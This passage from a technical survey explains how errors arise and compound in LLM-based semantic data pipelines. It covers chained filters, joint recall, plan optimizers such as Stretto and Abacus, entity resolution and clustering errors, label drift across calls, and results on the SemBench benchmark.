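The system also gives an interval meant to contain the judge's count 90% of the time. One part of the interval accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. The other part accounts for errors in the calibration table. It multiplies the estimate by a low factor and a high factor, which the team derived from past queries with known results. In the patient example, the interval runs from 418 to 2,808, and most of its width comes from these factors.

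The main test covered 2,119 estimates for hundreds of customers. The team repeatedly divided the customers into three parts, using one to fit the table, another to fit the factors and the last to test the result. The intervals contained the judge's count in 92.0% of test cases, but they were wide, with a median width of 1.59 times the count. In an earlier study with a first version of the calibration, intervals that allowed only for chance contained the judge's count 54% of the time.

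The estimates summed to 1.15 times the total of the judge's counts, although the calibration was nearly unbiased when averaged over individual records. A calibration that is right on average can still be wrong for individual conditions. Suppose two conditions each have 1,000 records, all with the same score, and the judge accepts 20 records for the first condition and 180 for the second. The judge accepts 10% overall, so the table correctly assigns that score a probability of 10%. But this predicts 100 matches for each condition, which is five times the judge's count for the first and 44% too few for the second.

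Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. Over 1.66 million pairs of scores and verdicts, the first version of the table predicted 1.01 times as many acceptances as the judge gave. But its estimates totaled 2.26 times the judge's counts for conditions that matched fewer than 1% of the filtered records, and 0.90 times the judge's counts for conditions that matched more than 20%. These errors do not necessarily cancel in a grand total, because the largest sets of records contribute the most to it.

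In a test on larger sets of records, doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 records reduced the median error only from 29.5% to 29.3%. The team also tried a standard correction that adjusts the probabilities to each query's own match rate. This brought the total to 0.96 times the judge's total, but raised the median error of the individual estimates from 28.7% to 66.7%. The total improved only because large errors in opposite directions offset each other.

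All of these figures measure agreement with the production judge, not with human readers, and Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues do not study the judge's accuracy. If the judge were the manufacturer's filter, a SignalCount estimate of 4,740 injury letters would be scored as perfect because it matched the filter's count, even if that count were wrong.

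## How errors combine across a chain of operators

The manufacturer's table depends on more than the filter. For an injury letter to land in the right row, the filter has to accept it, the extraction step has to name the right product, and the standardizing step has to give that product its standard name. If each step handles a letter correctly with probability a, then all k steps do so with probability

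aᵏ.

With three steps at 95%, the whole chain is right for 86% of injury letters. With ten such steps it would be right for 60%. The rule assumes that:

- errors at different steps are independent
- every step has the same error rate
- no later step repairs an earlier mistake
- the result needs every step to be right

When steps have different error rates, one can multiply their individual accuracies. For example, 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 is about 0.86. Not every letter goes through every step, however. An ordinary letter that the filter correctly rejects never reaches the extraction step, so only the filter's decision has to be right.

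Repair makes a bigger difference. Suppose the manufacturer passes the 4,740 accepted letters through a second injury filter, which also has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and the two filters' errors are independent. The second filter keeps 1,620 of the 1,800 real injury letters and only 88 of the 2,940 false alarms. Under the rule, accuracy should fall from 96.9% to 93.8%, but it rises to 99.5%, and the count drops from 4,740 to 1,708, much closer to the true 2,000. The gain depends on the filters' errors being independent. If half the false alarms also pass the second filter, the count is 3,090.

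### Three filters in a row

Now suppose the manufacturer wants letters that report an injury, involve a child and ask for compensation, and uses one filter for each condition. Of the letters in the corpus, 1,000 meet all three conditions. Each filter wrongly rejects 100 of these, so each has a recall of 0.9. The joint recall depends on which letters they reject:

| Overlap between the misses | Letters kept | Joint recall |
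|---|---|---|
| All three filters miss the same 100 letters | 900 | 0.90 |
| The misses are independent | 729 | 0.73 |
| The filters miss 300 different letters | 700 | 0.70 |

Whether or not the filters' errors are independent, joint recall is at most the lowest single recall and at least 1 minus the sum of the miss rates (or zero, if that sum exceeds 1). Ten filters with a recall of 0.9 each have a joint recall of 0.35 if their errors are independent, but without independence it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

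Misses probably overlap when the letter itself causes them, for instance because it is badly scanned or has the important facts on its last page. Joint recall is then closer to 0.9 than it would be if the misses were independent. Misses overlap less if each condition is hard to recognize in a different sort of letter.

Even these bounds hold only if the manufacturer measured each recall on letters that meet all three conditions. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two filters on medical images, one for signs of pneumonia and one for signs of lung cancer. Each may do well on its own and still do badly on images that show both. If the corpus held 10,000 injury letters, an injury filter that found 9,000 of them would have a recall of 0.9. But the 1,000 it missed could be exactly the ones that also involve a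 child and ask for compensation, in which case the joint recall would be zero.

### How different mistakes travel

A missed letter produces no row, so later steps can't restore it, and a person who checks every letter behind the final table won't find it. Kim (2026), in *When Plans Change Answers*, notes that a miss can instead add a row when the query contains a negation. If the manufacturer asks which products have no injury letters, a missed letter can put a dangerous product on the list.

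A false acceptance stays in the data, so a later filter can remove it. In Kim's example, a filter selects product reviews that report a battery fire, and a second condition checks whether a customer reports the same defect. If most of the reviews that wrongly pass the first filter are about unrelated defects, the second condition removes them, and the early mistakes only add some model calls. The manufacturer's original pipeline has no such second condition. Its extraction step only identifies the product a letter is about, and ordinary complaints name a product too, so all the false acceptances reach the table.

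The effect of a wrong extracted value depends on the operators that follow. Suppose the language model writes "H300" for a letter about the H200 heater. In a table of letters by heater, the H200 row loses a letter and the H300 row gains one, but the total stays right. If the H300 doesn't exist, matching the letters to the catalogue drops this one, so the wrong value becomes a miss. If it does exist, the match attaches the H300's sales figures to an H200 accident, and nothing in the row looks odd. The mistake does no harm if the table only counts heaters as a group.

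Later steps usually receive an earlier decision without information about how uncertain it was. For example, a filter passes on the same "yes" whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), describes how systems often reduce information about uncertainty to a simpler form before the next component uses it.

Joins can multiply a mistake. In Kim's example, a retailer wants to contact everyone who ordered a product with a review reporting a battery fire. A cheap model estimates the probability that each review reports a fire, and the filter accepts reviews with a probability of at least 0.5. Kim assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the reviews given a probability of 0.3 report a fire.

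| Review | Probability | Orders of the product | Decision | Expected errors, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2 | Accept | 0.04 wrongly included |
| 2 | 0.90 | 40 | Accept | 4 wrongly included |
| 3 | 0.60 | 5 | Accept | 2 wrongly included |
| 4 | 0.30 | 100 | Reject | 30 missed |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | Reject | 0.15 missed |

The filter's expected recall is 0.88 when counted in reviews but only 0.58 when counted in orders, which is what the retailer cares about. The figure for orders is low almost entirely because of review 4. If the retailer asks a perfectly accurate model about that review, expected recall in orders rises to 0.998. Asking about review 3 instead would leave it at 0.58, even though the cheap model is less confident about review 3.

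The same reasoning applies to the reference models discussed earlier. Suppose reviews 1, 2 and 4 actually report fires, and the reference model is wrong only about review 4. It is right on four of the five reviews, but a system that copies it perfectly finds only 42 of the 142 orders.

A later condition can also reduce the number of results lost to an early miss. Kim adds a second condition that only 20 of review 4's 100 orders pass, each with a 90% chance of being a true match. Rejecting the review then loses an expected 5.4 orders instead of 30.

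### Predicting the quality of a whole plan

A query optimizer is the part of a database that decides how to run a query. For semantic operators, it chooses a model and a method for each step, and the full set of choices is called a plan. There are far too many plans to test. In the optimizer Abacus (Russo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a single map operator can run in about 2,800 ways, so three of them allow some 22 billion combinations.

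Abacus therefore tests operators separately. It runs a selection of methods for each operator on a few examples and scores the outputs against labels, or with another model where labels are missing. It then estimates the quality of a plan with M operators as

q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_M,

where each factor is the estimated quality of one operator. This is the aᵏ rule with unequal rates. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail, for example when a filter reads a summary written by an earlier step, since a poor summary makes the filter worse too.

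The estimate seems good enough for choosing between plans. On a task of listing drug reactions from medical reports, Abacus's plans scored 0.261, against 0.216 for the next best system, though Abacus also had more methods to choose from. But an optimizer only needs to rank plans roughly correctly, while an analyst who wants to know how far to trust a result needs the product itself to be accurate.

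The same experiments offer some evidence that longer chains do worse. In ten trials, DocETL's optimizer split the task of finding clauses in legal contracts into pipelines of two to seven steps. The F1 score reached 63.7% with a three-step pipeline and fell as low as 35.3% with seven-step ones. The pipelines also differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause.

Other systems set a quality target for each operator, but these targets don't guarantee much about a chain. With LOTUS's default settings, each operator may miss its target in one run out of five. For three filters, this only guarantees that all three meet their targets in at least 40% of runs, and even then joint recall can be well below 0.9. Stricter targets help if errors are independent. Kim calculates that two filters with a recall of 0.95 give a joint recall of 0.9025, and that each would need about 0.975 for a joint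 recall of 0.95.

Sanmartino and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by testing the whole pipeline at once. Their system, Stretto, works as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of records, 100 in the main experiments, and runs every candidate method for every operator on each of them.
2. It replays the stored outputs to see what any combination of methods would have returned.
3. It compares each combination's final output with that of a "golden plan", which uses the largest model for every step. Each record that the golden plan returns is a success if the cheaper plan also returns it and a failure if not.
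4. From the successes and failures, it calculates a lower limit that recall exceeds with 95% probability. It does the same for precision.
5. It searches for the cheapest plan whose lower limits meet the user's targets.

Because each record passes or fails the pipeline as a whole, the result already reflects any overlap between the operators' mistakes, and there is no need to know which operator failed.

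Stretto initially treats every recall value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the golden plan returns 40 of the sampled records and the cheaper plan returns all 40, the lower limit on recall is 0.93. If the cheaper plan misses one, the limit drops to 0.89, which is too low for a target of 0.9. The target is much harder to meet when matches are rare. A sample of 100 complaint letters would contain about two injury letters, and even if the cheaper plan returned both, the lower limit would be only 0.37, so Stretto would fall back on the golden plan.

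Sanmartino and colleagues tested Stretto on five datasets, including paintings, basketball reports and company emails, with 60 to 80 queries per dataset and up to four semantic operators per query. They allowed Stretto to miss the recall and precision targets 5% of the time each, and it stayed close to that rate. When they divided the targets evenly among the operators and used LOTUS's optimizer, 7.6% of queries missed the recall target and 7.1% missed the precision target. A version of Stretto that assumed independence missed at least one target on three of the five datasets.

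So assuming independence broke the guarantee, though not by much. But the team built these queries by combining conditions at random. The conditions in an analyst's query are often related, like an injury and a claim for compensation, so their errors may be more strongly correlated.

Stretto's guarantee is also relative to the golden plan. On 15 queries with human labels, plans tuned to match the golden plan usually still met their targets when scored against those labels, but failed somewhat more often than when scored against the golden plan. Users can give Stretto human labels to tune against instead, but it then sometimes finds that no plan can meet the target, because even the largest model isn't good enough.

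Optimizers also reorder operators, which never changes the answer in an ordinary database. Kim proves that reordering semantic filters and joins does not change the answer either, if the system always makes the same decision about the same text. The answer can change when a system sets its cut-off scores using a sample of the data that reaches the operator.

Suppose there are 90 reviews of niche products, each with one order and a 0.98 probability of reporting a fire, and 10 reviews of popular products, each with 100 orders and a probability of 0.80. The target precision is 95%. If the system filters before joining, the expected precision across the 100 reviews is 96.2%, so it accepts them all. After the join, the expected precision falls to 81.5%, because most orders are for the popular products. If the system joins first, it calculates precision over the orders, finds that it is below the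 target, and sends the doubtful ones to a better model.

Kim simulated 200 databases like this. Filtering first met a target of 0.9 for both recall and precision in 62% of them. Joining first met it in 96% but cost far more. The gap depends on the simulated data. In an earlier version, the cheap model was less sure about the popular products, so both plans sent those reviews to the better model, and filtering first met the target in 93% of databases, compared with 96% for joining first. Kim has not yet tested any of this on a real system.

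### What happens to errors in working pipelines

Most experiments on how errors spread use agents, here meaning model calls with different roles that pass text to one another. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Across 140 questions, they inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output, for example by changing a dollar amount by 15–40%.

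Without access to the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the wrong numbers in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop to errors changing form and becoming harder to check, as when a wrong cost figure becomes a wrong growth rate and then a confident sentence about rising costs.

Part of the fall may simply be due to wrong numbers dropping out of the text. In a second experiment, with a different model and no checks, 96.8% of the wrong numbers were present after the first stage and 60.7% in the final report. The report may still include conclusions based on the missing numbers, so leaving them out is not the same as correcting them.

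Singh and Pawar then added a check after each of the first three stages, which compared numbers with reference figures and passed corrections to the next stage. This reduced the share of wrong numbers in the final report to 16.2%. With a single check at the end, the share was 58.4%, but that check could only flag wrong numbers because no later stage could correct them. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for correcting errors early than for detecting them early. The early checks also need reference figures that an analyst may not have.

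The checks provide a good test of the independence assumption. Individually, they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the wrong numbers. All three missed 23.1%, close to the maximum possible 24.6%. If the misses were independent, that figure would have been 10.6%. The later checks added very little because they almost always missed the wrong numbers that the first one missed.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behavior of single agents can predict an error's effect on the final answer. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements, such as chains, debates and voting groups, on questions from ten subject areas and datasets. They ran each question with and without an inserted error, and another model scored how much each agent's input and output changed.

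From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent responds to an error, and combined the estimates along the routes that messages take. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that predicted the final effect directly. So multiplying along a chain can work well if someone has measured how each step responds to faulty input, and not only how often it fails on good input. However, the predictions concern how much an answer changes, not how likely it is to be wrong.

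*QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) measured how differences between two runs on the same input spread through a pipeline. For each connection between steps, it divided the difference in the later step's output by the difference in the earlier step's output. A ratio above 1 means the difference grows. The study covered two commercial conversational systems and a public question-answering chain that writes a search query, retrieves documents, repeats both steps and then answers.

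| Connection | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Commercial system: first planning step to ranking of search results | 9.0 |
| Commercial system: ranking of search results to written reply | 0.34 |
| Public chain: first search query to second search query | 3.2 |
| Public chain: last retrieval to answer | 0.28 |

Differences often grew in the early steps and shrank in the last one, probably because many sets of documents support the same answer. In the other commercial system, the product of the ratios along a route was within about 4% of the measured effect. But averages can hide wide variation. On connections in that system with an average ratio slightly above 1, the difference shrank in most pairs of runs but grew up to sevenfold in a few. Nilayam and Nayak also compare the two runs only with each other, not with a correct answer, so a small ratio may just mean that both runs reached the same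 wrong answer.

Singh and Pawar's chain only partly resembles a document pipeline. In their chain, each agent receives only the previous agent's text. The manufacturer's extraction step rereads the original letter, so it could detect that nobody was hurt if its instruction covered injuries. The standardizing step receives only a product name, so it can't detect that the name belongs to a different letter. Agents can also send work back for revision, which a simple sequence of database operators doesn't do.

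An agent's mistake also tends to affect only one answer, while a filter that misreads a common phrase repeats the mistake on thousands of letters. Summarizing a large corpus is most like the agent experiments, because the later calls receive only the model's own notes.

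## Errors in deciding which records name the same thing

The manufacturer's third step is to replace the various names of a product with one standard name, which database researchers call canonicalization. This depends on entity resolution, which means deciding which records refer to the same real-world thing. The manufacturer can match each product name to its catalogue. It has no such list of accidents or injured people, so it must compare the letters with one another to count those.

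Suppose 120 injury letters are about the H200 heater and 60 are about a toaster. If the pipeline leaves the heater under three names, with 50, 40 and 30 letters, the table lists two products too many and the toaster ranks first. This error is a false split. A false merge puts two different products, such as two heaters, under one name, so the table lists one product too few. When both errors occur, the number of products can be right even though several rows are wrong.

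Whether two records name the same thing depends on the question. *EcoTable* (2026), a paper on combining tables from different sources, describes a language model that treated Alphabet Inc and its subsidiary Google Cloud LLC as the same company. They are separate companies in tax filings, so merging them produced a wrong financial total, though the merge might suit a question about the whole corporate group. Two restaurants in a food court may share an address and a phone number, and only the analyst can set the rule for whether they count as one business.

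### Comparing records in pairs

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Blocking narrows the work to pairs of records that look similar.
2. Matching judges whether the two records in each remaining pair refer to the same entity.
3. Clustering turns the matched pairs into groups, ideally one per entity.

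Blocking is necessary because n records form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 50 million for 10,000 records. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) put the cost of having a language model judge a million pairs at about $450, so judging all 50 million would cost about $22,500. But if blocking separates two records that name the same thing, as can happen when a scanning error turns "Heuslein" into "Hauslein", the matcher never compares them.

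Even a tiny error rate matters when there are so many pairs to compare. Ten thousand records form about 50 million pairs, so a matcher that wrongly links one in 100,000 non-matching pairs would create about 500 false links. Suppose the records are letters about 5,000 accidents, with two letters for each. If the matcher also found all 5,000 true links, about 9% of its links would be false. If the false links fell at random, they would merge about 900 of the accidents with others and reduce the count to about 4,500.

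A larger corpus makes this worse, because doubling the number of records quadruples the number of pairs. With 100,000 records and the same error rate, there would be about 50,000 false links among 50,000 accidents. If these links were random, they would join roughly 80% of the accidents into a single cluster.

Real errors, however, fall mostly on pairs of records with similar names or few details, and blocking keeps these pairs. Blocking therefore removes fewer false links than the drop in the number of pairs compared suggests, and the damage is heaviest among entities that resemble each other.

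### How one false link merges two groups

Clustering often relies on transitivity: if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. This is true of real entities and saves many comparisons, but a matcher's answers may not be transitive.

Pavani and colleagues give the example of three records named Sakura Sushi. The first has a Portland address and phone number, and the third has a Seattle address and phone number. The second has only the name, so it conflicts with neither. The matcher scores the first and second records at 0.91 and the second and third at 0.88, and accepts both pairs. Transitivity then merges the Portland and Seattle restaurants, although the matcher never compared them. A letter that mentions only "the accident with your heater" could join two accidents in the same way.

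When a matcher links record A to B and B to C, comparing A with C directly can expose an error. If the matcher rejects that pair, at least one of its three decisions must be wrong. *TransClean* (2025) uses such inconsistencies to find and remove false links.

Scores for single pairs can hide this kind of damage. Suppose the H200 and H300 heaters have 100 letters each, and the matcher accepts all 9,900 correct pairs and one false pair, for a precision of 99.99%. Transitivity then puts all 200 letters in one cluster, which contains 19,900 pairs, 10,000 of them false, so precision over the cluster's pairs is just under 50%. Purity, a cluster-level score that measures the share of records belonging to the most common entity in their cluster, is 50%.

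Pair scores give large clusters a lot of weight, even when calculated on the final clusters. Merging two products with 100 letters each creates 10,000 false pairs, while merging two products with one letter each creates one. Each mistake lowers the product count by one, so an analyst who wants that count should also compare the number of clusters with the true number of products.

Pavani and colleagues tested three ways of clustering on six public datasets. A language model labeled the training pairs, and smaller, cheaper models did the matching. The simplest method puts each record in the cluster of its best match and doesn't follow links any further. The second applies transitivity to every link, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same cluster.

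The third method, verified merge, starts from the simplest method's clusters. When an accepted link connects two clusters, it takes up to three typical records from each and has the matcher compare every pair across the two samples. It merges the clusters only if the matcher accepts all these pairs. In the table, precision and F1 refer to pairs of records in the final clusters.

| Dataset | Precision, best match only | F1, best match only | F1, transitivity | F1, verified merge |
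|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geo Settlements | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (5 million records) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Pavani and colleagues conclude that transitivity is safe when precision without it is above 0.9, and that it creates giant clusters when precision is below 0.5. Their results fit this rule only loosely. Transitivity worsened the results on Geo Settlements despite a precision of 0.994, because it chained together distinct settlements that resembled each other. Results collapsed in two cases, at precisions of 0.509 and 0.500, but worsened only a little on DBLP-Scholar, at 0.411. How far false links spread seems to depend on which records they connect as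 well as on how common the links are.

Verified merge had the best or joint best F1 on four of the six datasets. But on MusicBrainz it did much worse than the simplest method, probably because the extra comparisons used the same inaccurate matcher. Fixed rules, such as never matching two records with different phone numbers, can help because they don't depend on the matcher. Adding such rules raised purity on the restaurant data from 53.1% to 84.4%.

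### When the model sees more than two records

A language model can also compare a new record with a whole cluster, which gives it more evidence but introduces a new kind of error. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on French public contracts, where an official number identifies each supplier. They showed models between one and sixteen records of a company, then asked whether another record belonged to the same company. Some of these test records came from other companies with similar names.

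Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of similarly named companies as matches when given one record and 24.5% when given sixteen. In six open models, this error rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. Recall also rose, from 11% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 5. The open models' ability to tell companies apart improved only a little, so most of the change was a greater tendency to accept matches, whether correct or not.

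One false merge also made the next more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from another company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8%. A model could therefore merge the records of small suppliers into those of large ones with similar names, making a market look more concentrated than it is.

The effect of cluster size didn't appear in the Czech and Bulgarian data, where one record with a full address usually identifies the company. For the French suppliers, setting a stricter acceptance threshold with labeled examples kept precision about the same as when comparing with a single record, and five of the six open models still found more true matches.

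Very large clusters are a sensible place to look for false merges. In *LLMpedia* (2026), an encyclopedia written by language models, the cluster for the University of Oxford contains 1,814 other names. Many of these merges may be correct, but a person could check a sample.

Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models*, asked a model to sort a set of records into groups in a single call. This generally worked best with nine records from four entities, and accuracy fell markedly in sets of more than nine or ten. For larger datasets, their system sorts many small sets, picks one record to represent each group, and sorts the representatives in further rounds. If a record resembles another group more than its own, the system reorders the set and has the model sort it again.

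On the Cora citations, with GPT-4o-mini, this method took about 280 calls instead of the 30,230 needed to compare pairs. It scored 0.71 on a cluster measure that penalizes both false merges and false splits, while comparing pairs scored 0.67. Newer models may do better and handle larger sets. Wang and colleagues later ran the method with models such as GPT-5-Mini, and it scored between 0.59 and 0.85 on the same kind of measure across eight datasets.

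When a model sorts a whole set of records into groups at once, it tends to produce false splits. When Han and colleagues tested this, their models left a record out of its proper group more often as the set grew. Fu and colleagues' system also keeps groups from the same call apart in the next round, so a false split may persist. The same model could therefore count too few suppliers when it adds records to clusters one by one and too many when it sorts them in sets.

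### Entities and the relations between them

Many analyses also need to know how entities are connected, such as which company owns shares in which. *Beyond Tables* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Doc2DB-Bench to test this, using 203 documents that average about 43,000 tokens. A system must turn the documents into a database with separate tables for entities and relations. In one financial report, a model might create a second, incomplete entry for a company, or record that two companies invested in each other when only one had invested in the other.

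| System | F1 for entities | F1 for relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 63.2 |
| DocETL, using GPT-5.4 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

These scores, out of 100, measure how many table cells are right. When testing relations, Liang and colleagues gave each system the correct entity tables, so entity errors don't explain the lower relation scores. In a working pipeline, entity errors would add to the relation errors. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on entities but worse on relations, so an accurate list of companies is weak evidence that the ownership links between them are right.

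Newer models may score higher. A language model wrote the documents from existing databases, with deliberate difficulties such as two people with the same name, so error rates on ordinary business documents could be quite different.

### Names that drift between calls

When a pipeline reads each document in a separate call, no call has access to the names that the others produced, so the names multiply. In *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026), three small open models wrote labels for 13,210 reports of software problems, one report at a time. Each model produced between 5,925 and 8,020 different labels, and around 60% of these appeared on only one report. Some labels were synonyms, such as "ui" and "user interface".

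Merging synonyms afterwards requires deciding how similar two labels must be. Johnston and colleagues pooled the models' labels, dropped those that only one model had used for only one report, and grouped the remaining 6,172 by similarity of meaning. The number of groups ranged from 165 to 4,976, depending on the cut-off. After looking at the results, they chose a cut-off that gave 529 groups. A low cut-off grouped unrelated labels such as "regression" and "image processing", while a high one separated "documentation" from "docs".

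*One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, had 618 verified findings, some of which repeated the same error. A language model grouped them into about 265 distinct errors, while a similarity measure gave 352 at a cut-off of 0.80 and 529 at 0.90. *SemCEB* (2026), a benchmark for estimating the size of query results, leaves out grouping, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what the operator should return, so there is no true number of groups to compare estimates with.

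The analyst can avoid much of this drift by giving every call the same fixed list of labels. Johnston and colleagues reduced their 529 groups to 275 labels by removing names of particular tools and keeping general terms. For instance, they dropped "redis" and "tidb", two database products, but kept "database". The general labels can be used across many projects, but a count based on them can't show that one database product causes most of the trouble.

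A fixed list can also hide anything its author didn't expect. If the manufacturer lists burns, cuts and shocks, a model may put a new kind of injury in the nearest category. An "other" category helps if someone reads what ends up there. The model can also pick the wrong entry from the list. In *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, 2025), models matched names in tables to lists of candidates, and some answers were wrong in the same way on every run.

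One compromise is to use a list of labels that grows during the analysis. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes a system that sorts customer-support tickets by topic in this way. For each ticket, the system retrieves the most similar existing labels, and the model reuses one, writes a new one or marks the ticket as having no real content. Model calls that run at the same time can still give one new topic different names, so the system starts with one batch at a time to label common topics early, and merges any new label that is very similar to an existing one.

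Oliya and colleagues compared the resulting topics with those from a different model and procedure, using 4,000 tickets from each of four companies. Agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.44, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. This was higher than for the company's previous clustering method, but the two sets of topics still divided the same tickets quite differently.

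## What benchmarks with known answers show

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, which researchers can use to compare systems. For a question about thousands of documents, someone first has to find the right answer without relying on a language model. SemBench does this with datasets in which people have already labeled every item.

One of its queries counts the positive reviews of the film *Taken 3*. The system under test uses a language model to classify each review as positive or not. To find the true count, Lao and colleagues replace the model call with a condition that checks each review's human label, and run the rest of the query as normal SQL. The same substitution works for joins and classification, as long as the labels contain the information the query requires.

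SemBench could have used a strong model's answers as ground truth, which would work for any dataset. *Benchmarking Semantic Query Processing Systems*, a UTN Data Systems post by some of SemBench's developers, explains that they preferred human labels because better models could invalidate earlier scores.

Some of the data is artificial. For the wildlife queries, the team assigned each animal photo and sound recording to a random city, to allow queries about which cities have elephants. Because the cities are random, the model's mistakes should be about equally common in all of them. Comparing these cities therefore can't reveal whether the filter makes more mistakes on one group than on another, which is the problem that made heaters look more dangerous than toasters.

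### Scores that mean different things

SemBench uses four measures, depending on what a query returns. All of them equal 1 for a perfect answer, but they treat bad answers differently:

| Result | Measure | Score of a worthless answer |
|---|---|---|
| A count, sum or average | 1 / (1 + relative error) | 0.5 for always answering zero |
| A set of rows | F1 | 0 for returning nothing |
| A ranking | Spearman's rank correlation | About 0 for a random order |
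| A grouping | Adjusted Rand index | About 0 for random groups |

Relative error is the gap between the reported and the true value, divided by the true value. The manufacturer's filter counts 4,740 injury letters instead of 2,000, an error of 137%, so its count would score 0.42. A broken filter that rejects every letter would count zero, an error of 100%, and score 0.5. F1 ranks the manufacturer's filter higher, at 0.53 compared with 0 for the broken one.

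Spearman's correlation compares the positions of the items in two rankings. The adjusted Rand index looks at every pair of items and checks whether two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. It then adjusts for chance:

index = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance).

The index does not depend on the names of the groups, so a model that labeled every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive" would still score 1.

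An average over all four measures is therefore hard to interpret, and even comparing two scores can mislead. Lao and colleagues observe that systems did better at finding cars with engine problems (0.99–1.00) than cars in crashes (0.69–0.90), and suggest that models do better on narrower questions. But *Prune First, Decide Fast* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same two queries, reports that SemBench scores the engine query by relative error. False alarms and misses can cancel out in that score, but not in the F1 score used for the crash query.

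### Results on SemBench

SemBench has 55 queries in five scenarios: film reviews, wildlife, an online fashion shop, damaged cars, and questions about tables, texts and images from Wikipedia. Lao and colleagues tested four systems, all with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are the average scores by operator, where a dash means that the system doesn't offer it:

| Operator | LOTUS | Palimpzest | ThalamusDB | BigQuery |
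|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Join | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Map or extract | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.82 |
| Rank | 0.58 | 0.60 | – | 0.61 |
| Classify | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.79 |

Some text filters got perfect or nearly perfect scores. On a query for a few positive reviews of one film, three systems scored 1.00 and ThalamusDB scored 0.92. That query is easy because a system can return a few clear cases and leave out the doubtful ones, which it can't do when counting. On two queries that reduce film reviews to a single number, every system scored either 0.64 or 0.74, meaning its answer was off by about 56% or 35%.

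The systems often got very different results from the same model. On one filter over product images, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.87. The systems use different prompt templates, and Lao and colleagues found that longer, more detailed templates tended to give better results but cost more.

Shortcuts also affect accuracy on joins. Palimpzest asks the model about every possible pair. LOTUS first compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the items, and asks the model only about pairs whose embeddings are close enough, so it can miss true matches. ThalamusDB puts ten rows from each table into one prompt and asks for all the matches among them. On one join between film reviews, Palimpzest scored 0.68, ThalamusDB 0.57 and LOTUS 0.21. ThalamusDB was by far the cheapest of the three, at $0.15 compared with $7.72 for Palimpzest.

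Some audio queries were difficult. The three systems that accept audio scored between 0.00 and 0.09 on a query for recordings of cars with a dead battery.

A few queries can largely determine a system's average score. LOTUS averaged 0.95 on the wildlife queries and the other systems averaged 0.40 to 0.53, but LOTUS could run only four of the ten. All the systems tied on two of those four, and on the other two, which limit the number of results, LOTUS scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

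Lao and colleagues also varied the amount of data from half to eight times the size used in the main tests. In the shop and Wikipedia scenarios, quality fell for all systems as the data grew. Both scenarios include joins, which may explain the drop, since false matches can grow faster than true ones when a matcher compares records in pairs.

Quality stayed stable for cars and rose slightly on some wildlife queries, such as finding the cities that have both zebras and impalas. With more photos, a system has more chances to recognize each animal in each city. The query also gets easier, because with enough photos randomly assigned to cities, the right answer is every city.

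In *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, Glenn and Samuel (2026) ran the BlendSQL system with Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for a single graphics card. This setup matched or beat the average of the four earlier systems on 57% of queries, and its total cost was $0.58 instead of $226.64.

The average of four systems can be easy to beat, however. In the Wikipedia scenario, BlendSQL scored 0.85 against an average of 0.71, but BigQuery's 0.32 pulled that average down, and Palimpzest scored 0.88. BlendSQL also did worse on audio. On a query about recordings of damaged cars, its model answered "no" for every recording and scored 0, while the three earlier systems that accept audio all scored 1.00.

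The other newer results are for JEVDB, a system by Wang and colleagues. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of writing text. The fast version, JEVDB-Flash, accepts an item if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. It had the best or joint best score on 14 of 21 SemBench queries without images or sound. On the two film-review queries whose answer is a single number, its error was about 14%.

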